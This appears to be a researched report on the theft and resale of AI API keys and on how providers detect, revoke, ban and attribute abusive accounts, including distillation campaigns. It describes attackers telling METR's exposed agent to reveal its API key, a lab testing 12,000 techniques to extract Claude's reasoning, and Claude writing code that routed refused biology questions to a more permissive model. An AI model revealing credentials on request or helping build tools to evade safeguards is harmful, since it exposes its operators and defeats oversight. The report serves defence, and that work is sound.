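
A key inside a mobile app is just as exposed, since anyone can download the app and unpack it. Anthropic found an operator who used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for keys and other secrets. It suspects the operator is an affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it.

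Other thieves look for configuration files that a web server exposes by mistake. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers holding Amazon credentials that raise an alarm when used. In six days, one operator posing as AI companies' web crawlers took 53 of these credentials and tried each one on Amazon Bedrock within ten seconds.

Malicious software can copy keys and login sessions directly from an infected machine. Anthropic describes websites that offered discounted access to AI models and persuaded visitors to install fake versions of tools such as Claude Code. The software kept collecting credentials after a victim reset an account, so the thief received the new ones too.

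A gateway is an especially valuable target because it routes requests to several AI providers and holds a key for each. *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) reports that thieves used a flaw in LiteLLM, a popular gateway, to turn a limited key into an administrator's. Heaton reports that thieves also try the default administrator key, which some owners never change.

A supplier can also lose its customers' keys or its own. In October 2026, an intruder used a key from an inactive account at Comet, which makes software for testing AI applications, to obtain 29 AI keys. Brinsa (2026), in *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing*, notes that the account had no administrator rights and that an AI provider warned Comet of the unusual activity.

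Attackers who can reach an AI agent can sometimes get its API key just by asking for it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys in March. *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. A fault in the AI-written application silently disabled the login, which left the agents' control panel open to the internet for several days. The attackers found the panel, told an agent to reveal its API key, and used the key for three weeks.

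### How thieves test a key

A thief with thousands of keys has to find out which ones work, preferably without alerting their owners. Some thieves send deliberately invalid requests or check whether logging is on, as in the MITRE case, but the usual test is a short, valid request. Duggan reports that one group limited each answer to a single token to keep the volume below alert thresholds. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that the victim's detection tools missed these tests.

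| Sign | What the thief may be doing | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A call that lists the available models | Finding out what the key can reach | A developer is setting up new software |
| An answer limited to one token | Testing the key cheaply | Software is checking that the service is up |
| A new model, region or network address | Using the key from elsewhere, or looking for spare capacity | The company has launched a product or moved a server |
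| An AI service switched on for the first time | Preparing to spend the victim's money | A team has started a new project |
| An unfamiliar key, user or service account | Making sure of access after the first key stops working | The company has hired someone |
| A sudden rise in volume | Reselling access or running a large job | A sale or a planned test has started |

A deployer can use much stricter rules than a provider to detect stolen keys because it knows what its own software sends. If the travel agency's chat always uses one model and allows 500 tokens per answer, a single request for one token or for a list of models is enough reason to investigate. The provider can't apply that rule to everyone, but it can see when one network address sends the same short prompt with keys from forty customers.

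High volume is a weaker sign of theft for customers whose usage already varies a lot. METR regularly runs large evaluations, so the thief's traffic didn't stand out immediately. Comparing each key's usage with its own history would have worked better than watching METR's total, provided that the researcher's key normally had little traffic.

These checks have to run automatically. Heaton describes a Microsoft report from November 2026 in which an attacker's AI agent took five minutes to go from searching for a secret to taking data from the victim's cloud key store.

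Amazon's threat intelligence team published its own report on 13 November. It had set up decoy servers that looked like AI services, and from 3 October to 5 November it received requests from agents built on ARTEX, an open-source tool for security testing. According to Heaton, the requests included the agents' notes on their own campaigns. *Pirater pour survivre* (Baba Aissa, 2026) also describes how thieves used ARTEX to steal keys, which they then used to run their own agents. In the largest campaign, those agents searched for more keys.

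The agents graded each key by whether it worked and what it could access. They rated any key that had been public for more than 30 days as low value, presumably because its owner would have disabled it or other thieves would have used it up. An owner who discovers an old leak should still revoke the key, since a low rating from one group of thieves doesn't make it safe.

### Jet Night

CyberInsider reports that Sysdig, which coined the term LLMjacking, recorded more than 85,000 requests to Amazon Bedrock in one day of attacks in July 2024. By 2026, one thief was making that many requests in about 80 minutes.

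That case comes from Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November by its threat intelligence group and Mandiant, its incident-response business. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the victims worked in finance, retail, technology and transport across North America, South America and Asia Pacific. In several cases, the thieves had got into the victims' cloud accounts and switched on AI services that the victims had never used but were billed for.

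Google found that some criminals specialise in stealing access and others in reselling it. The resellers run gateways, which Google calls "LLM mixers", that pool stolen keys, measure each customer's use and hide where the requests come from. A customer sends a prompt to the mixer, the mixer forwards it with a stolen key, and the key's owner is billed. When one key stops working, the mixer can move the customer to another.

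One such service, Jet Night, offered unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. Duggan puts the usual price of an equivalent legitimate plan at $100 to $250. A thief supplying Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second. Google also reports that the service left one victim with nearly $1 million in model costs. Jet Night would have needed the revenue from almost 16,700 monthly subscriptions to pay that bill itself.

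Google concludes that Jet Night depends on stolen keys to make a profit. Jet Night has used its public Telegram channel to announce outages, which Google believes happen when victims notice the theft and revoke their keys, according to Heaton. If so, revoking keys faster protects their owners and also hurts the reseller, whose paying customers lose service.

One attacker in Google's report also tried to evade revocation by repeatedly creating service accounts, using them briefly and deleting them, which Google calls "burn and rotate". Meanwhile, the attacker watched the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing. Duggan adds that the short-lived accounts helped thieves get around rate limits.

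### The cost of an hour's delay

If nearly $1 million in charges built up during the eight hours in which the thief made 500,000 calls, the theft cost:

$1,000,000 ÷ 8 = $125,000 an hour

This figure is probably too high, because Google may be describing charges that built up over a longer period. At $125,000 an hour, the average call would cost $2 and use 400,000 tokens at an illustrative price of $5 per million. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Google's summary of its cases, which also mentions losses of more than $100,000 in a single day and, separately, totals of $1 million "before access was revoked".

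The table therefore uses $125,000 an hour as an upper estimate and compares it with two slower cases, assuming a constant rate of spending in each.

| Case | Cost per hour | Ten minutes' delay | Eight hours' delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| METR, $600,000 over three weeks | $1,190 | $200 | $9,500 |
| Google's cases, $100,000 in a day | $4,170 | $690 | $33,000 |
| Jet Night's victim, if $1 million in eight hours | $125,000 | $20,800 | $1,000,000 |

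The delay has three parts:

loss = cost per hour × (hours to notice + hours to decide + hours to disable)

Suppose a stolen key costs its owner $4,170 an hour. The owner takes six hours to notice the theft, spends an hour getting permission to disable the key, and then waits five minutes for the change to take effect. The owner loses about $29,500, including $25,000 before noticing the theft, $4,170 while getting permission and $350 while waiting for the change to take effect. Letting the engineer on call disable keys without asking for permission would save far more than a faster revocation system.

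A provider can also reduce the loss before anyone has decided whether to revoke the key. Suppose the travel agency normally spends $40 an hour. If its spending jumps at midnight, the provider could limit the key to three times the usual rate and alert the agency. Even if nobody responds for eight hours, the bill for those hours can't exceed $960. The help chat would keep running, although some customers might get errors when the thief uses up the allowance. Such a limit works poorly for an organisation like METR, whose legitimate usage can multiply overnight.

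### Three weeks on one key

A stolen key can have worse consequences than the bill. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters took AI keys from several companies they had broken into and used them to run their own attacks. According to Anthropic, stolen keys give a thief something to sell, free computing, and cover, because the activity appears under the rightful owner's name.

The thieves used one of these keys for about three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity company and continued an attack on a non-profit they had already breached. One of the thieves also used the key to work on a shop for stolen payment cards whose web address imitated the French national police's.

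A spending alert might have missed this misuse if the key's owner was a heavy user. The content of the requests was a better clue, because someone was suddenly using a software company's key to help break into other companies. Anthropic banned accounts associated with the group.

Another attacker, a French-speaking hacktivist, used only stolen keys to run a campaign against European political parties for a month. The attacker's software searched public container images (ready-to-run software packages) and tested any keys it found. It then rotated requests among the working keys, so that part of the attacker's traffic was hidden in each owner's. Rotation defeats a simple volume alarm, just as spreading requests over many accounts defeats a count of flags per account.

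### Revoking a key

If a key has leaked but nobody has misused it, the owner can create a replacement, switch the software to it and then disable the old key, without interrupting service. If a thief is already using the key, the owner should disable it before switching to a new one. This causes an outage, but a short outage usually does less harm than continued theft, and a company can shorten it by keeping a spare key ready.

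1. Disable the leaked key. If the service offers a choice, disabling is better than deleting because it keeps the key's record for the investigation. The owner should also cancel any large jobs the thief has queued, since these may keep running without the key.

2. End the sessions and temporary credentials that came from it. On Amazon's cloud, for example, someone with a long-lived key can exchange it for temporary credentials that last up to 36 hours. Disabling the original key doesn't cancel them. The owner has to remove the permissions of the user or role behind them, or block all sessions that began before a certain time.

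3. Look for anything the thief created. This includes keys, users, service accounts, model subscriptions and newly activated AI services. The owner should search the audit log as well as the current list of accounts, because an attacker who uses "burn and rotate" deletes accounts after using them.

4. Issue a replacement with only the permissions the software needs. The owner should deliver it through a secrets manager, a service that stores credentials and gives them to authorised programs, so that no one has to paste it into code.

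5. Find the leak and close it. If the old key came from an infected machine, the replacement must stay off that machine until someone has cleaned or rebuilt it.

6. Watch for the thief's return for several weeks. Failed requests with the old key are useful here, because they show which network addresses the thief or the thief's customers are using.

The third step matters because a thief with a powerful key can create other ways in. Red Sky Alliance describes a case, investigated by the security company Fortinet, in which a thief used a leaked Amazon key with full administrator rights to create a new user and subscribe to AI models. Deleting the leaked key would have left that user in place. According to Heaton, the attacker in one of Google's cases disguised such an account as an internal billing tool.

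After stealing METR's API key, the attacker added an SSH key to the server, which allowed remote logins. If METR had replaced only the API key on that server, the attacker could have logged in and copied the new one.

Revocation also takes time to reach every server. A large service keeps copies of its key records in many places, and some servers cache a key's status to avoid looking it up at each request. Those servers still accept the old key until the change reaches them. OpenAI's revocations take effect within seconds, but other services may be slower. The simplest check is to keep sending small requests with the disabled key in each region the company uses until they fail in every region.

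Five minutes of this delay would cost about $10,400 at the upper estimate for Jet Night's victim. The larger danger is that the thief's software could detect that some requests are failing and create a new key through a server that still accepts the old one. The owner should therefore repeat the third step once the old key has stopped working everywhere.

### Limits that make a stolen key less useful

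Researchers at Stony Brook University tested what happens to keys with and without restrictions. Heaton reports that they put working keys for Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic in 300 decoy container images on eight public registries. A bot tried one of the Amazon keys 7.86 seconds after publication. The OpenAI keys went unused for weeks, and then someone spent their whole balance in under 24 hours. The researchers think the keys were passed to someone else in between.

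Every AI key that thieves drained had unrestricted permissions. This suggests that restrictions help, although thieves may have skipped restricted keys because easier ones were available. In that case, a company would still benefit from restricting its keys, but the benefit would shrink if everyone did so.

The table compares the main limits, using the cases above.

| Limit | Where it helps | Where it fails |
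|---|---|---|
| A separate key for each application | METR's stolen key reached only public models | A thief with administrator rights can create more keys |
| A list of permitted models | A thief can't run the most expensive models on a key for a simple chat | METR needed access to many models for its work |
| A list of permitted network addresses | Keys copied from code or apps won't work on the thief's computer | METR's attacker could log in to the server itself |
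| Credentials that expire within hours | The Stony Brook keys would have expired before anyone spent their balance | hrbrmstr's thief used credentials within ten seconds |
| A spending cap | METR had none, and lost about $600,000 in credits | A thief may do serious harm without spending much |
| Automatic scanning of public code | The owner can revoke a key found on GitHub before a buyer uses it | METR's key leaked from a running agent |
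| AI services switched off by default | Some of Google's victims had no use for them | A thief with enough rights can switch them on |

A spending cap would have reduced METR's loss the most. With a limit of $1,000 a day on the researcher's key, the thief could have spent at most $21,000 in three weeks, less than 4% of the actual amount. The researcher might also have noticed the theft much sooner, because the agents would have failed each day once the thief reached the cap. After the theft, METR improved its monitoring and added spending alerts to keys where it could.

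A usage cap is stronger than an alert, which only helps if someone acts on it. But a thief can use up the allowance and stop the owner's product, so a company should set a separate cap for each application. A travel agency's help chat can then keep running if someone steals the key for its marketing tool. The company also needs a cap on the whole organisation, because a thief who can create new service accounts could otherwise get a fresh allowance with each one. Only an administrator outside the affected project should be able to raise that cap.

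Short-lived credentials work well against resellers, who need time to check, price and sell a key. They do little against malware that stays on a victim's computer, since it can copy each new credential as it arrives. Scanning is also usually too slow to stop bots that test cloud keys within seconds, but weeks passed before thieves used the OpenAI keys, which would have given a scanner plenty of time to find them.

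The easiest measure is to switch off AI services in cloud accounts that don't use them, and to alert the security team whenever someone turns one on. Google recommends treating any unauthorised activation as a critical incident. In the cases where the victim had never used the service, that alert would have come before the first charge.

### Who pays

Contracts for cloud and API services generally make customers responsible for use of their credentials, so a refund after a theft depends largely on the provider. The provider may ask whether the customer protected the key and reported the theft quickly. The customer should send the provider the key's ID, the unfamiliar network addresses, and the times when the theft began and when the customer disabled the key. These records also help separate the thief's charges from the customer's own.

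In Google's cases, the thieves passed the cost to the victims. METR wasn't billed because its provider had donated the credits, so the provider bore the cost. The $600,000 is the price METR would otherwise have paid, which may be more than the provider spent on the computing.

A provider that charges customers in full for stolen use can earn money from it, while one that refunds them has a direct reason to detect theft early. All providers have some reason to act, because stolen access takes up computing capacity and lets criminals use their models without accounts of their own that could be banned. Customers who can't afford a large bill for stolen use are safer with prepaid credit without automatic top-ups, or a hard spending limit, where a provider offers either.

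### Microsoft's action against Storm-2139

Revoking stolen keys one at a time leaves the reseller in business, so Microsoft took a reseller to court. In late July 2024, it found that someone was generating illicit content with its customers' keys for Azure OpenAI, which provides OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. The thieves had collected the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*.

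Their service sent customers' requests through a proxy server that added a stolen key to each one and made it look like ordinary Azure traffic, as Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme* (2025) explains. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Security Affairs reports that the group's creators built the tools, its providers adapted and supplied them, and its users generated the images, many of them sexual or of celebrities.

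Microsoft revoked the group's access and added safeguards. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia. The court issued a temporary restraining order and allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft names cybercriminals who created explicit deepfakes*. Microsoft later named four alleged members, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Exposes LLMjacking Cybercriminals Behind Azure AI Abuse Scheme*.

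The lawsuit came about five months after the discovery, so a court case is too slow to limit a victim's bill. It can still remove the website and software that many abusers share, and identify people who would otherwise return under new names. teiss reports evidence that the group also targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google, and one provider revoking its keys wouldn't have prevented that.

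The lawsuit disrupted one group but did not end the trade. Techzine reports that the average market price of an AI account doubled in 2026. Some proxy services also supply the trade by opening fraudulent accounts of their own.

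## Blocking abusers who open their own accounts

A person who signs up under a false name can create a new key whenever the provider revokes the old one, so the provider has to act on the account itself, and often on hundreds of others run by the same people. Its responses range from refusing a request to banning every account it can link to the group.

### Six measures, from mild to severe

| Measure | Cost to an honest user | What an attacker learns |
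|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | A missing answer and some rewording | Which wording failed |
| Slow the account | Delays and failed jobs | Roughly how much traffic attracts attention |
| Restrict models or features | A weaker model, or software that stops working | Which models and features the provider guards most closely |
| Require proof of identity | Time, and a passport scan in another company's hands | That the account now needs a convincing identity |
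| Ban the account | Loss of the service, and perhaps of a product built on it | That something gave this account away |
| Ban every linked account | The same loss, possibly for a whole company | Which accounts the provider linked and which it missed |

A refusal inconveniences an honest user the least, but an attacker can reword the request, try again and learn a lot from the results. Anthropic describes an AI lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, and the lab used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. A provider can make such experiments harder by suspending an account after a set number of refusals, but it needs a higher limit for known security researchers.

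Slowing an account does little against an operator who has thousands of them. It's still a good first step while a reviewer looks at the case, because it limits the damage and is easy to reverse.

A provider can also restrict all new accounts without accusing anyone in particular. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing certain earlier parts of a conversation, to guard against distillation. Honest newcomers have to rewrite any software that makes such changes. The rule also makes older accounts more valuable to resellers, so the provider should watch for old accounts that suddenly change owners.

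### How a provider links accounts

In three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, according to Just Security. One proxy service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. To disrupt such a network for long, the provider has to identify which accounts are connected.

| Signal | What suggests a link | Why honest accounts may share it |
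|---|---|---|
| Payment | The same card, or a run of similar virtual cards | One company pays for several teams |
| Network | The same addresses or proxy service | Staff or students use one connection |
| Device | The same browser and hardware details | A company buys identical laptops |
| Timing | Accounts opened together, or used in turn | A course or a new project begins |
| Prompts | The same long instructions | Many people use the same software |

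Operators try to remove each of these signs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes software that registers accounts automatically and gets past text-message checks, browsers that disguise the device, and tools that pool accounts from several AI companies. Google suggests providers look for network data associated with the pooling services.

Shared prompts can be harder to disguise than payment cards or addresses, because the operator's software often sends the same instructions from every account. According to Anthropic, the software in the largest distillation campaign added the same text to each request. An operator can vary the wording, but then has to check that every version still works.

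No single signal is enough for a ban. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to one abuse ring, and it has identified one of the 100. Of the other 99, 50% share the known account's network, 60% its timing and 80% its prompts. Of the 99,900 honest accounts, 1% share its network, 2% its timing and 0.1% its prompts.

| Rule for linking an account | Network's accounts found (of 99) | Honest accounts caught (of 99,900) |
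|---|---:|---:|
| Same network | 50 | 999 |
| Same network and timing | 30 | 20 |
| Same network, timing and prompts | 24 | 0.02 |
| Same prompts, plus network or timing | 63 | 3 |

Requiring all three signals almost never flags an honest account, but it misses three quarters of the network. The last rule finds far more of the network but would wrongly ban about three accounts unless a person checks the list first.

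These figures are valid only if the signals are independent, and often they aren't. Forty students on the same course may open accounts in the same week, use the university's network and paste in the same assignment. A provider should look for a single innocent explanation for all the signals.

### Attributing accounts to an organisation

Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a proxy network's suspicious traffic before it acts, which it says allows more comprehensive enforcement than banning accounts one by one. Once investigators know who is behind a campaign, they can look for that organisation's accounts that have never been flagged. When Anthropic shut down the network of fake dating apps, for example, it banned accounts held by the operator's employees as well as the throwaway ones. A provider can also ban new accounts the organisation opens without waiting for further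 abuse.

Anthropic identified the labs behind the February campaigns through request metadata, matching network addresses and other signs of shared infrastructure, according to The Hacker News (2026). Proxy services make this harder because many customers' requests pass through the same accounts. The service with 20,000 accounts deliberately mixed distillation requests with unrelated traffic. Investigators may have to attribute each stream of requests separately, even within one account.

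A company can also hide behind another company. Anthropic reports that MiniMax, a Chinese AI lab, set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The service offers only models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect exchanges with those models for training, which is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial.

### The distillation campaigns disclosed in September 2026

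On 10 September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of illicit distillation. The table shows Anthropic's figures for the five labs whose traffic the company counted. The last column shows average requests per account, calculated for the periods in which Anthropic gives both numbers.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
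| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | About 860 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 over ten days | About 6 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated | – |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |

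Together these campaigns produced about 190 million exchanges. In February, TechInformed reported a total of more than 16 million for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, made through about 24,000 accounts.

The traffic per account was often unremarkable. Even at the peak of the Alibaba campaign, each account averaged one request every 100 seconds, and an honest company's help chat can easily send more. The accounts relaying Moonshot's customers averaged about six requests a day, fewer than many people send to a chatbot. Zhipu (known as Z.ai outside China) rotated through 273 busier accounts during a ten-day campaign against Claude Opus 4.8, and each averaged about 280 requests a day. That average counts only the 770,609 exchanges in one part of Zhipu's system, so the true average may have been higher.

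The Alibaba campaign is the clearest example of ban evasion. Its first pool held nearly 5,000 accounts, which used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and internet connections that looked residential. When Anthropic banned that pool, the traffic quickly moved to a second one. Some of the accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the labs seem to have shared suppliers.

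Anthropic's count also changed. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported an earlier figure of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Even if all of them took place after 1 May, the later total leaves about 122 million for the eight weeks to the end of July, or more than 2 million a day. Either the traffic rose sharply after 5 June, or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba, which would mean that its first investigation missed much of the campaign.

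These are Anthropic's findings about its competitors. Anthropic can count the traffic on its own service, but it infers who sent that traffic, and outsiders can't check those inferences without the logs. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (2026) offers some independent support for the general claim, but not for the details about particular companies' fake accounts. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train domestic ones.

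The accused companies have mostly let others argue their case in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed published its article. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in June. In it, Tian Feng, formerly of a research institute at SenseTime, calls distillation a common technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. In September, Anthropic named SenseTime as one of the seven labs.

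China's foreign ministry rejected the September report as a smear, according to Now Finance's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*. Three US security agencies had made similar accusations days earlier, and China's commerce ministry said those had no basis in fact or law. The commerce ministry also says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

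Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but these labs are accused of using false identities and stolen cards, which would be grounds for a ban whatever the accounts were for.

### Blocking at once or watching first

An abuser can keep doing harm while investigators watch. But an early ban warns the abuser, who may switch to accounts and methods the provider doesn't know about. It also stops the traffic that would have exposed the rest of the network. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists investigation and attribution before disruption, though the company's filters can block individual requests throughout.

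How much an early ban achieves depends on how fast the operator can replace the accounts. Suppose a provider has found 500 of a network's 5,000 accounts, each of which sends 600 distillation requests a day. If it bans them and the operator replaces them in half a day, the ban prevents:

500 × 600 × 0.5 = 150,000 requests

Now suppose the provider watches for a week, finds 4,500 accounts and bans them together. If the operator needs ten days to replace them, the ban prevents:

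4,500 × 600 × 10 = 27 million requests

If the operator has a second pool of accounts ready and needs only half a day to switch to it, as may have happened with Alibaba, the figure falls to 1.35 million requests. That's still nine times as many as the early ban prevented. The week of watching allowed only about 150,000 extra requests, because the operator would have replaced the first 500 accounts anyway.

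This calculation works for distillation, where no single request does much damage, but not for a weapon or a break-in, where one good answer may be enough. Watching is also dangerous when an abuser is using the model to build something that will keep working without it. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a surveillance system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic believes that a consultant to the country's intelligence service built it with Claude. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account didn't affect it.

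A provider can choose by severity:

| Kind of case | First action | How long to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Possible mass casualties, or danger to someone's life | Block the request, save the evidence and suspend the account | Not at all |
| Fraud or a break-in with real victims | Block every harmful request and warn the victims | At most a day, and only if the blocks hold |
| Large-scale copying or resale | Limit the volume and map the network | Up to two weeks, then ban all the accounts together |
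| Minor rule-breaking by one user | Refuse and warn | No special investigation |

Someone outside the investigation should approve any decision to keep watching accounts and set an end date. Otherwise, investigators who hope to find one more account can always justify another week. If harm rises before that date, the provider should ban the accounts it has found.

An early ban hampers an investigation less if the provider has saved the account's logs. The provider gets no new traffic from the suspended account, but it can still look elsewhere for similar prompts and payment details.

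### Wrongful bans and appeals

Any ban can be a mistake, and banning linked accounts can spread one mistake to many accounts. If the provider wrongly connects the travel agency to a reseller, the agency may lose its help chat, its staff's accounts and any new account it opens to ask for help. It therefore needs a way to appeal without logging in. The provider should tell the agency which rule it supposedly broke, but can keep its detection methods secret. Someone who didn't make the original decision should review the appeal.

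Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025, received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The reversals amounted to about 3.3% of appeals and 0.12% of bans.

Neither percentage is the error rate. The 3.3% describes people who appealed, including abusers who had nothing to lose by trying. The 0.12% treats everyone who stayed silent as guilty. Some honest users may not know they can appeal, while others just open an account with a competitor. Reviewers may also reject a good appeal. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, then:

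wrongful bans = reversals ÷ (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

Anthropic doesn't publish the two shares, so the table tries some possible values.

| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 100% | 1,700 | 0.12% |
| 20% | 50% | 17,000 | 1.2% |
| 5% | 50% | 68,000 | 4.7% |

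All three rows fit the published figures. Even the true share of bans that are wrong would be hard to interpret. Banning a reseller's 5,000 fake accounts adds 5,000 correct bans to the total, which lowers the share of mistakes without making honest customers any safer. Those customers would learn more from the share of honest accounts that Anthropic bans each year.

A provider can estimate how many of its bans are mistaken by having new reviewers examine a random sample without seeing the reasons for the first decision. If they find 20 mistakes in 1,000 bans, the error rate is probably between 1% and 3%. The provider should sample group bans separately, since one wrong link between accounts can affect hundreds of them.

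Anthropic's figures also predate the large group bans of 2026, so they can't show whether those bans caught more honest users.

A provider can follow its rules and still ban someone who did no harm. In May 2026, Anthropic banned two researchers for using Claude from unsupported countries. They had used it to redesign toxins, largely for medical purposes. If a reviewer considered only whether they had broken the location rule, their appeal would fail, however useful their research was.

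### Identity checks

Anthropic can ask users to prove their identity if it detects signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. The check makes each fraudulent account more expensive. Suppose an operator pays $5 to open an account that sends 860 requests a day, and that needing an identity that passes the check raises the cost to $50. The table shows what the accounts for a campaign of 151 million requests would cost, excluding charges for using the model.

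| Cost of one account | Each account lasts ten days | Each account lasts one day |
|---|---:|---:|
| $5 | $88,000 | $880,000 |
| $50 | $880,000 | $8.8 million |

Making accounts ten times as expensive or banning them ten times as fast would each raise the operator's costs tenfold, and doing both would raise them a hundredfold. A large technology company could afford even the highest of these costs, but many small resellers couldn't.

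There are serious objections to identity checks. A store of passport scans is a target for thieves, and a journalist or dissident may have good reason not to submit a scan. Some people have no accepted document. Others live in a country that the provider doesn't serve, so they get banned if they answer honestly. Criminals can also pay real people to pass the check for them.

If a provider checks identity only for suspicious accounts, most customers avoid the check, but honest people flagged by mistake have to show a passport. The provider can reduce the privacy risk by using an outside verifier that deletes the documents and returns only a result and a code unique to that person. The provider could then see that one person had verified fifty accounts, without knowing who it was.

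An identity check also can't establish what someone intends to do. The people in Anthropic's five biology cases were working scientists, and many of them could presumably have proved who they were. MiniMax's shell company might have passed a check of its registration papers alone.

### Trusted access for researchers

Some legitimate work needs answers that a provider has good reason to refuse to the public. A security tester may have to prove that an attack on a client's network works, and a vaccine researcher may have to study what makes a virus spread. In a trusted-access programme, the provider checks such people and then relaxes particular filters for them.

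Anthropic's two toxin cases are its main argument for these programmes in biology. Its classifier let most of the work through because it is designed to stop novices from making known weapons, whereas these researchers were studying new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Their requests would have looked much the same either way. Anthropic concludes that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. A stricter filter could also have stopped this work, but it would have stopped many drug researchers too.

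A useful application for access covers the project as well as the person. For a security tester, the provider can ask for the network owner's written permission and a list of the systems to test. For a biologist, it can ask which laboratory will do the work and whether a biosafety committee has approved it. The provider can then limit access to the approved subject and to named users for the length of the project, and keep logs that a reviewer can compare with the application. If an account approved for testing one client's network starts sending requests about a hospital's network, the provider should flag it.

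Approval has its own risks. An approved account is worth more to a thief, so it needs stronger login checks and short-lived keys. The paperwork also favours large institutions over independent researchers, who find many security flaws. And paperwork is a poor way to screen state programmes, because their scientists may have excellent credentials and official approval for work that worries others. For example, a letter from the military institute behind the chikungunya project would only have confirmed Anthropic's concern.

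### What providers share

A provider often sees only part of an operation. The dating-app studio, for example, also used other companies' models for images and short replies. Zhipu aimed one campaign at another American lab's best model and used Claude mainly to grade the results, so neither provider could have seen the whole campaign in its own logs.

Anthropic shares findings with other labs when those labs' models are involved. In the dating-app case, it also told Apple and Google who the publishers were and how the apps evaded store reviews. It also published the operation's web domains and one of its network addresses. Other companies can search their own records for such details without seeing anyone's conversations. Providers could also exchange hashes of a campaign's fixed prompts or payment details, though only exact copies would match.

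Anthropic reports abuse to authorities both routinely and in exceptional cases. Its transparency figures show that it reported 5,005 pieces of content to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the second half of 2025. It also told government authorities about the chikungunya platform. It wants more than an exchange of information on distillation, and has asked the US government for help (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*).

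Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one lab wrongly lists the travel agency's address as part of a proxy network and three others block it automatically, the agency has to win four appeals and may not know which lab made the error. Each lab should check a shared name or address against its own evidence before blocking it. The lab that supplied the entry should send a correction if an appeal succeeds. It should also date the entry, because a network address used by a reseller this month may belong to an honest company next month.

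### Where blocked abuse goes

A blocked user can often try another model. The chikungunya platform's developers wrote software that sent a competitor's model the questions Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned their accounts, they extended the system and wrote a test that failed if a sensitive biology question reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. The developers described the code as a way to deal with excessive refusals, and Claude wrote much of it.

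Zhipu made a similar move. It first tried to distill the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up after Fable's safeguards made the results worse. Its employees then switched to Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

Blocking achieves more in such cases when the abuser's alternatives are weaker. A researcher outside the US studying how bird flu adapts to mammals used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models block that kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mainly clerical help, far less than a stronger model could have given. If an equally strong model with weaker safeguards is available elsewhere, blocking may delay the abuser by only an afternoon.

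Distillers can also work without accounts. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, who got them from applications and routing services that kept copies. Account bans can reduce the future supply of such transcripts but can't recall the ones already sold. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, is pessimistic about stopping the trade altogether. Providers can still make it slower and more expensive, which helps more with a new model than with one whose answers are already on sale.

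## Working out what the attacker obtained

After blocking an attacker, a responder has to go through the stored exchanges and answer four questions:

1. Did the model give harmful help?
2. Did it reveal private data or hidden instructions?
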